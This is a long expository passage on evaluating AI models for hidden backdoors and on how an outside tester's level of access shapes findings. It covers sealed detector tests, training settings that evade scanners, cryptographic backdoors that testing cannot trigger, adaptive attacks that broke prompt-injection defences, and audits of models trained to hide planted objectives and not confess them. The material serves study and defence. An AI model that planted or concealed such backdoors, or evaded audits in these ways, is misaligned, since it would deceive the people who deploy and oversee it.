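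Their other, stronger reason is that a model contains many harmless features that work just like backdoors. For example, the model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would find this one and many others, so the evaluator needs a way to decide which of them matter.

Methods presented as assuming nothing about the goal still make an assumption about it at some step. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues can find candidate phrases without knowing the goal. But its last step checks for answers that become alike in one experiment and for insecure code in the other. The researchers chose each test to suit the backdoor they had planted. Neither test would detect a trigger that made the model subtly biased towards one company.

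Bulut's experiments suggest that an evaluator can work from a brief describing what the customer ordered, without knowing what an attacker wanted. When the brief ruled out any change of address, GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models. When the brief allowed requests to go to ".invalid" addresses, it flagged only one, although the weights were the same. In addition to the brief, the evaluator had instructions to look for changes relevant to security.

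A company that commissions a coding model can write such a brief in a few sentences. Writing one for a general chat model is much harder because the model is supposed to do almost anything. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups. They could tell that the model's later training had changed how it handles these topics, but not whether anyone had intended the change.

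## How far a search without the trigger can be trusted

Researchers who build a scanner usually plant the backdoors they test it on. They know what the triggers look like when they choose the scanner's settings, so a good score may partly reflect that knowledge. An evaluator deciding how far to trust a clean result needs tests in which someone else chose the triggers and kept them secret from the researchers.

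### Sealed tests on hidden models

The US intelligence research agency IARPA started a programme called TrojAI in 2020, which ran tests of this kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives the results. IARPA paid several research teams to build detectors, and NIST led the group that made the models to test them on.

The programme focused on finished models. Many organisations get a model from a supplier or public repository, or fine-tune one that someone else trained, and can see little or none of the original training data.

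NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, NIST published some models, told the teams which ones had backdoors, and kept other models secret. Each team packed its detector into a container (a file with a program and everything it needs to run) and uploaded it. NIST ran the container on the hidden models, on a virtual machine with no network connection, and published the score. The team could not look at the hidden models or adjust the detector during the run.

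Teams could submit about every twelve hours, so they could still learn something about the hidden models from changes in their scores. To check for this, NIST kept another set of models that it used only occasionally.

The triggers included coloured polygons on traffic signs, phrases in text, and filters that tinted a whole picture, which are harder to find for a scanner that looks for a small patch. Other triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one part of the picture or in one colour. To make the models this selective, NIST also trained them on correctly labelled pictures that had the trigger on the wrong sign.

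The main score in later rounds was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Results by type of model

The teams mainly used two approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. In weight analysis, they computed statistics of each model's weights and trained a classifier on the published models to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The table gives the best AUC for six of the rounds, as reported in the chapters on each approach.

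| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

In the object-detection rounds, results depended heavily on the choice of test models. In August 2022, all the models were trained on one dataset and had one of two designs, and trigger inversion and weight analysis did equally well. In February 2023, NIST used several datasets and more designs. Trigger inversion still did well, but weight analysis dropped to 0.75. One team's simple linear classifier, which had scored 0.96 in the earlier round, was barely better than guessing.

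In one comparison that held the dataset and trigger type fixed, weight analysis also became less accurate as model size rose. A large model has more room for a backdoor to be spread over many small changes. It also has more weights to compare, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from. The researchers warn that other differences between the models may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

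Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially for larger models. But it takes a lot of computing. In August 2022 the detectors had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours on average for one object detector. A team led from Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

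The perfect score on language models is limited evidence because the hidden set had only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors and a detector caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, by the same calculation as for a run of failed attacks.

These backdoors were also unusually easy to expose. The trigger and the planted response were both fixed strings, and the models had learned them so well that they completed either one from its first word. For example, a model given "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, found the planted response without looking for the trigger. It started from each token in the vocabulary and checked whether the model assigned unusually high probability to what followed.

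NIST later planted backdoors with no fixed response. One made the model answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to it. BAIT would have much less to detect in that model, because the advertisement is different every time. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, which seems a fairer summary than the 1.00 in the table.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

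False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A clean model can have a weakness that looks just like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan, and it often comes from a shortcut in the training data. For example, if a model has mostly seen cows on grass, grass alone may push it towards the answer "cow".

A success-rate threshold can't easily separate natural trojans from planted ones. The Purdue team found that patches computed on ordinary object detectors could succeed more than 50% of the time, while its reconstructions of planted triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, because a reconstruction is rarely exact.

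To address this in image classifiers, the team built a tool called Ex-Ray. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray compares the neurons the pattern acts on with those that normally distinguish the two signs. If they are largely the same, the pattern probably imitates features of a real speed-limit sign, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

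NIST also reduced false alarms by training its models to resist adversarial examples, as far as was reasonable, and leaving out models with low accuracy. That is sensible for testing whether detectors find planted backdoors. But the models an outside evaluator gets may have had no such training, so the evaluator should expect more false alarms than the teams had.

Many published defences don't allow even this comparison. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, note that almost all of them report results only on backdoored models. A detector that flags every model would get a perfect score on such a test.

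### Detectors that fit one kind of backdoor

Reese and colleagues tested whether the detectors had become too specialised by running those from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Many did well only on their own round. One team's detectors for the middle round did well on it but poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors generalised better with each round, so specialisation wasn't inevitable.

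The detectors often scored better on the published models than on the hidden ones, as expected. There was no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden models through repeated submissions, which suggests the sealed testing worked.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by using several detectors together. In one round, the programme's analysts combined five detectors from three teams and measured the combination's cross-entropy on models not used to build it. A perfect detector scores 0 on this measure, and one that outputs 50% for every model scores 0.69. The combination scored 0.149, while the best combination from a single team scored 0.233.

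Combining detectors helps less if they were all trained on the same kind of backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that the backdoors in benchmarks are planted with ordinary training settings. An attacker has no reason to keep to those settings. The attacker only has to train the model once, and may accept a slightly less reliable backdoor if it is harder to find.

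They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to classify texts, and planted each backdoor at three training intensities:

- **Moderate:** 3% of the training examples were poisoned, and training stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time.
- **Conservative:** only 0.5% were poisoned and the learning rate (the size of each training step) was half as large. Training stopped at the same point.
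- **Aggressive:** 3% were poisoned, the learning rate was five times the moderate one, and training went on for 200 passes through the data.

They then ran three detectors that had done well in competitions. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion, and the third is a classifier trained on weight statistics. On 140 models from a TrojAI round, half of them with backdoors, PICCOLO had caught 81% of the backdoored models and the other two had each caught 69%.

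Changing the training intensity was often enough to evade the backdoor detectors. Both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate-speech dataset, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

Conservative and aggressive training defeat a search in different ways. With conservative training, the model learns the trigger only weakly. The loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could reach the right phrase and still not identify it as the trigger. With aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger and to almost nothing near it, so the gradients around the trigger carry hardly any information to guide the search. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further than usual, to a region where the weight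 classifier had no training examples.

The experiments used one small model and two datasets, and the backdoors only caused wrong labels. But the attacker just had to change settings in an ordinary training script. Although PICCOLO scored 81% on the TrojAI models, it caught almost none of the backdoors on one of the two datasets, even with moderate training. A detection rate from a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a different task.

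### Removing what a scan finds

A buyer who finds a backdoor may want to repair the model, since discarding it can be expensive. TrojAI's last rounds tested such repairs. For image classifiers, one team corrected the model's activations while it ran, which cut the attack success rate to 7% with little loss of accuracy. Language models were harder to repair. In a snapshot of the leaderboard, triggers still worked about 66% of the time on average after the top entry's repair.

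Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. Anyone checking a repair without the trigger faces the same problem as before the repair, because a search that finds nothing may mean the backdoor is gone or has become harder to find.

### A backdoor that testing can't set off

Better tools might fix some of these failures. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical tool can detect certain backdoors.

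In their example, a bank pays a supplier to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The supplier wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount.

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which checks whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is practically impossible. The supplier treats each input as a message m followed by some less important digits z, and adds a signature check to the honest model h:

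h̃(m, z) = −h(m, z) if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise

Here +1 means "approve" and −1 means "reject". In an ordinary application, z is not a valid signature of m, so the backdoored model h̃ gives the same answer as h. To reverse a rejection, the supplier computes the signature of m and writes it into z.

A tester with black-box access would have to forge a signature to find an input on which h̃ and h differ. If a forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a common standard in cryptography, it would take around 10²⁸ years at 1,000 queries a second. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help, because each message needs its own signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

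An evaluator with white-box access might notice the signature check by reading the weights, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it. But the evaluator still couldn't produce any input that sets off the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. But a customer who fine-tunes a model and finds that nothing has changed would probably become suspicious.

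### A backdoor that the weights don't reveal

The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works for a particular kind of network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

In the honest version, the trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The term ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by the corresponding number in gᵢ.

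The dishonest trainer follows the same procedure on the same data, but draws the gᵢ from a distribution built around a secret. They look random. However, adding a certain small key k to any input shifts each ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by roughly a whole number plus one half. Since

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

An evaluator would have to solve lattice problems to tell the doctored numbers from unaltered ones, and mathematicians believe these problems are so hard that new encryption standards rely on them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple network of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, but it assumes that a different problem is hard.

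This result is narrower than the signature one because it needs a layer that stays random, while training changes all the layers in most modern networks. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

A customer can defend against a backdoor without finding it. One way is to supply the random numbers used in training and require a cryptographic proof that the supplier trained the model with them as agreed. Such proofs take far more computation than the training itself. The customer can also add noise to every input, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change to the input, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can plan a bigger change.

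### Why no detector works against every attacker

Goldwasser and colleagues constructed particular backdoors, and Pichler and colleagues asked whether one detector could work against every backdoor. In their setup, an attacker replaces part of the training data, and somebody then trains a model on the altered data in the ordinary way. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples and must decide whether the data was poisoned, a task on which guessing is wrong half the time.

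If the number of possible training examples is infinite, then for every detector there is provably some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. This is true even if the detector gets the training data and a complete description of what clean data looks like.

For a finite number K of possible examples, they give a minimum size for the training set. Let α be the error rate the detector must achieve against every attack, and let β be the most that the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. The number of training examples N then has to be at least

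½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/(2α)) )

With a million possible records, an overlap of 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 479 examples. For greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, the minimum number of examples has more than 900 digits.

Suppose clean records are drawn at random from a million equally likely possibilities, while the attacker draws from a secret tenth of them. Until records start to repeat, both datasets are lists of different records, and an evaluator who doesn't know which tenth the attacker used can't tell them apart.

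But an attacker who does only this hasn't achieved anything. The definition requires poisoned data to differ from clean data but doesn't require the trained model to misbehave. Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the model does misbehave. Their detector checks whether the data look normal along one direction. The attacker knows this direction, and moves points and reverses their labels without changing the statistics along it. The detector finds nothing, although half the training data is poisoned.

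Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker, explicitly or implicitly, but they stress that detection can still work in specific cases, as many experiments show. Their conclusion supports a weaker form of the claim by Hughes and colleagues that a defender must know the attacker's goal, because an assumption about the form of the trigger or the training method could also be enough.

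### Checking each input while the model runs

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), study an easier task. Their defender doesn't judge the model as a whole. It sees one input while the model is in use and has to decide whether that input sets off a backdoor. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
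2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose it, they could make the honest and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

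With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 − c·d·ε, and never less than one half. Here c is a constant, ε is the fraction of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defence works well if ε is small compared with 1/d.

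The defender collects the model's answers on a small random batch of ordinary inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. A small batch probably contains no input that the backdoor affects, so the new function behaves like the model without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the model's actual answer, the defender raises an alarm.

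This procedure is too slow to be practical in general. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn quickly, and for decision trees of moderate size when all inputs are equally likely. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change. Large neural networks are probably closer to general circuits than to decision trees.

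The theory also assumes that the trigger comes from ordinary inputs, which doesn't fit a secret phrase that nobody would normally type. An evaluator testing a model before release has no suspicious input to examine, so this kind of defence is a job for the company that runs the model.

### Do the proofs cover ordinary fine-tuning?

In most of the experiments described so far, the backdoor came from ordinary training on poisoned examples. Whether the proofs apply to such backdoors depends on what the attacker controls.

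To plant the signature backdoor, someone must build the check into the network by hand. An attacker who only adds poisoned documents to the training text, as in Souly and colleagues' scenario, can't edit the weights directly, and gradient descent is unlikely to assemble a signature check from examples. To plant the random-number backdoor, the attacker must control a layer that training doesn't change. Fine-tuning usually starts from an existing model and adjusts its weights, so the attacker has no such layer to prepare.

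Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to fall short of their standard, and point to defences that look for statistical traces of poisoned examples in a model's internal representations. But they do not prove this, and those defences generally need the training data, which an outsider rarely has.

The theorem of Pichler and colleagues covers ordinary training on poisoned data, but it only guarantees that each detector has some attack it can't detect. It gives no reason to think that a typical poisoned dataset is such an attack, or that an attacker who has never seen the detector would find one.

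For fine-tuned backdoors, experiments are a better guide than the theorems, and their results aren't reassuring. Yan and colleagues evaded three detectors by changing training settings. Khilar's penalty hid a trigger from a method that had found every ordinary trigger. One of the TrojAI teams developed GRASP, a way of planting working backdoors that gradient-based searches miss. None of these attacks needed cryptography, but they beat particular detectors, and nobody has shown that the resulting models would pass all the others.

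A supplier who hands over finished weights can use any of these methods, including the signature backdoor.

### What an evaluator can say after a clean scan

The value of a clean scan depends on how many backdoors the scanner misses and on how likely a backdoor was to begin with. Take PICCOLO's results on the TrojAI models, where it caught 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. Suppose that one model in a hundred has a backdoor, which is only a guess for illustration. Among 10,000 models, the scanner would give:

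| | With a backdoor | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 81 | 396 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 9,504 |

A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%. Only 17% of flagged models have a backdoor, so a flag should lead to further tests before any accusation.

If the attacker has instead used settings that the scanner can't handle, and the scanner catches none of the backdoors, then 100 of the 9,604 unflagged models (1.04%) have one. The evaluator would learn nothing from the scan, although the report would read exactly the same as if the scanner had worked.

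An evaluator whose scan finds nothing shouldn't write that the model has no backdoor. To make a claim it can defend, it should name the scanner, the kinds of trigger and bad behaviour the scanner looks for, and the scanner's miss and false-alarm rates on similar models. If those rates come from a benchmark of small classifiers and the model under test is a large chat model, the evaluator should say so.

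An evaluator with the weights and enough computing power can measure a scanner's miss rate by planting backdoors in copies of the model, as a developer could. It can vary the triggers and training intensities, then have a colleague who doesn't know the triggers run the scanner. If the scanner finds all of 30 such backdoors, its miss rate for backdoors of that kind is probably below 10%. Most audit reports would be more informative if they included this figure.

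The value of the result also depends on whom the client distrusts. If the client trusts the supplier but worries about poisoned documents from strangers, hand-built backdoors are outside the threat model, and clean results from several different scanners are useful evidence. If the client distrusts the supplier, no practical scan can rule out a backdoor. The evaluator would then need evidence of how the supplier trained the model, including where the random numbers came from.

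## How the level of access changes what an outside tester finds

Someone who holds a model's weights can run every attack that works through a public interface, plus others that need gradients or activations. Let A(a) be the set of attacks that a level of access a allows. The model's robust accuracy against the best attack at that level is

R(a) = lowest robust accuracy under any attack in A(a)

A tester with white-box access can use every attack available with black-box access, so a model can't be more robust under white-box testing than under black-box testing. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the other way round.

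In practice, testers have limited time and skill, and run only a few of the attacks available to them. A tester who has the weights but uses a poor attack can find less than one who has only a public interface but uses a good attack. In studies that vary the tester's access and keep the model or defence the same, more access often helps, but sometimes it makes no difference or even worsens the results.

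### Attackers who know the defence

Carlini and colleagues applied Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, when they asked in 2019 that defences hold up against informed attackers. Running existing attacks at their default settings is therefore not enough to test a defence. Those attacks were tuned against older defences and may fail against a new one for reasons an informed attacker could easily get around.

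Carlini and colleagues describe resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum. Carlini and David Wagner had earlier tested defences against such an attacker, but only to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not stating that purpose explicitly, and they discourage other researchers from citing the work to justify such tests.

Six years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language model researchers had largely forgotten this lesson. Most tested their defences on fixed lists of known attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs and little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email). Most of the original papers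 had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two of the defences, both meant to keep an AI agent from following hidden instructions, were tested against ready-made and adapted attacks on the same benchmark. One defence marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People also broke both defences in an online competition with over 500 participants, producing 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

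The new attackers both knew the defence and worked much harder, so these experiments don't show how much of the increase came from knowledge and how much from effort. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed that attackers had a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A company that wants to know how long an attack on its product would take needs a different experiment.

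For image classifiers, simple programs that use gradients find attacks far better than people do, so a tester without the weights is at a serious disadvantage. For language models, Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. An outsider who knows how a chatbot's defence works and can send it many requests may therefore do well without the weights.

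### Full access with a weak attack

Even with access to the weights, a tester's results depend on the attack software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compares attacks instead of models. It covers 102 attacks on nine image networks. Each attack can use the network's gradients and has the same limit on how many times it can run the network.

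For each attack and network, AttackBench plots robust accuracy against the size of the change the attacker may make. A better attack makes this curve fall faster. AttackBench then takes the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each size, which gives a best-known curve for the network. An attack's optimality measures how close its curve comes to the best-known one, with 100% for a perfect match.

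The scores varied a lot even between versions of the same attack. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. They also found attacks that crashed or mixed up the numbering of the labels. Many libraries return the last altered picture the attack tried, even if an earlier one worked better.

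An optimality of 26% means that the network looked much more robust than it was, not that the attack fooled it on 26% of the pictures. An auditor with the weights, the defence code and the poor version of the attack would overstate the network's robustness and couldn't tell from the result that the software was at fault.

The best-known curve may be too optimistic, because it includes only existing attacks. The benchmark also covers small or sparse pixel changes, not patches. Still, it suggests an easy precaution. Before testing an unfamiliar model, an auditor can run the attack on a network whose weaknesses others have already measured. If the attack does much worse than the published figure, the auditor should repair or replace it.

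### Auditors looking for a planted behaviour

Unlike an auditor attacking a known defence, an auditor looking for a hidden behaviour doesn't know what counts as success. Someone searching for an unknown trigger has a similar problem.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a language model to give whatever answers reward models tend to score highly, including answers that exploit the reward models' errors. (A reward model grades another model's answers during training.) Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included examining the model's activations, running behavioural attacks and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the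 model inputs and read its outputs, and it didn't find the objective.

With only four teams, the experiment is weak evidence for deeper access, though it is often cited as such. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which it needed more.

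In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available chat model. They taught each behaviour to some models through sample conversations and to others through documents describing it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

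The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each pairing of model and tool, which made 896 runs per tool. The table shows some of the results.

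| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a second model writing many prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion or simulated user messages, without the second model | Black-box | About 35% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
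| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box, but white-box tools helped on some models. On models taught through documents and given the weaker training against confessions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models taught through conversations and given the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. The tool meant to make the model more honest made results worse overall.

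Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence and still not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In other runs it couldn't tell the useful output from noise, or it had the evidence but didn't work out what it pointed to.

Auditors may still need the weights despite this result. The agent was a small model with a limited budget, and a skilled person might have got more out of the same tools. Three of the white-box tools used only activations from 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. None of the set-ups gave the agent the training data, which the successful human teams had. The winning "black-box" tool also needs more access than a public chat page normally offers, because it requires an interface that continues raw text without the usual chat format.

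How the researchers trained the models mattered at least as much as the tools. On models trained on documents, the agent with the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the training against confessions was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. On models trained on conversations, the tool helped much less, and its advantage largely disappeared when the training against confessions was stronger. An outsider who doesn't know how a developer trained its model can't tell which success rate to expect.

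### The same model with its safeguards on and off

Companies usually add safeguards around a chat model, such as classifiers that block harmful requests and answers. A tester with access only to the finished product can't tell whether the model refused a request or a classifier blocked it.

In autumn 2026, the level of access affected what an outside tester found in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided several versions of the same underlying model. One had the full safeguards, one had the biological classifiers switched off, and one had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards.

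One of SecureBio's tests used requests about ways to evade biological screening. Every version of the model with the full safeguards refused them, but an early version with only the classifiers switched off rarely did. The model's own refusals, which had worked in earlier models, were largely missing. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

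A tester with only the finished product would have recorded perfect refusals throughout. The gap still mattered, because an attacker who gets past the classifiers faces only the model's own refusals. SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered its preliminary findings four days later and got the updated versions on November 6, eleven days before the public release. This comparison is cleaner than the contest between four teams because the model and the tester both stayed the same.

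A test with the safeguards off has the opposite limitation. It shows what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards, but not how hard defeating them would be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't describe the publicly available models.

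### Joint testing by government institutes

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published in September 2025, describe the work. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A universal jailbreak works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

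| Tester and target | Access | Findings | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | Two new security flaws | Fixed both within one business day |
| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Prototypes, a model without some of its guardrails, internal policies, the safety monitor's reasoning | More than a dozen detailed reports | Fixed product settings and enforcement, retrained classifiers |
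| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Prototypes, models with anything from no safeguards to all of them, design documents, live classifier scores | Five kinds of weakness, with no total given | Patched some and redesigned the safeguards after one |
| AISI on GPT-5.6, 2026 | The safety monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live classifier labels | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak |

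CAISI's findings depended on access and on expertise in both ordinary computer security and machine learning. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI's team then combined the flaws with a method for taking over an AI agent, and the whole attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

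Both companies report that deeper access improved the testing. Anthropic gave the institutes its safeguard designs and a record of known weaknesses so that they could aim at promising targets. They could also develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong safeguards. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards because blocking only that jailbreak would have left similar ones open. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI also credits the companies' non-public tools and safeguard details with improving its evaluations.

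None of this was a controlled experiment, since nobody gave a similar team less access and compared the results. The companies also chose what to publish. But the GPT-5.6 tests allow a rough comparison between a developer with full access and an outsider with less.

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It scored each jailbreak by how many tasks it let an attacker complete on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. The best jailbreak initially got 10.0% of the tasks past the safeguards, but this fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

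AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. The 0% figure was correct, but it covered only one attack. OpenAI had far more access than AISI, so access can't explain why AISI found jailbreaks that OpenAI's search had missed. The more likely explanation is that AISI's testers tried different things than OpenAI's did. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

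Inside access also makes it harder to judge the danger from ordinary attackers. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so AISI could keep trying after a real attacker might have been banned. By the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. The weaknesses were real, but an attacker without this access would have had more trouble finding them. A tester can report that an attack exists, how long it took to develop, and how many warnings it set off.

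The time it takes to find a jailbreak varies a lot between models and between kinds of request. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI describes finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher says that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Companies put the most effort into protecting a few areas, so testers who try different kinds of request can reach very different conclusions about the same model.

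For this reason, a company's own score is hard to compare with an outsider's. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase is good evidence of progress on those tests, but it doesn't predict how long an expert who studies Astra's safeguards would need to get past them.

An outside tester may also have no special access for a while. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies had already released the models, so until AISI got deeper access, it would have been in much the same position as any other customer.

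### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, starting from five limits of black-box testing. Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. The two sides disagree partly because they have different audits in mind.

The most important limit on robustness testing is that nobody can try every possible input. According to Casper and colleagues, a black-box tester therefore has to guess which inputs matter, and will often miss jailbreaks, adversarial examples and backdoors. O'Neil replies that a good auditor collects all the historical data it can get and checks how the system treated real people, rather than guessing.

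Auditing records of past cases works well for an algorithm that decides who gets medical care, because those are the cases the auditor cares about, but it won't reveal a backdoor that nobody has used yet. Years of records from a traffic-sign classifier would contain thousands of ordinary stop signs and probably none with the attacker's yellow square. Casper and colleagues are clearly right about unused backdoors.

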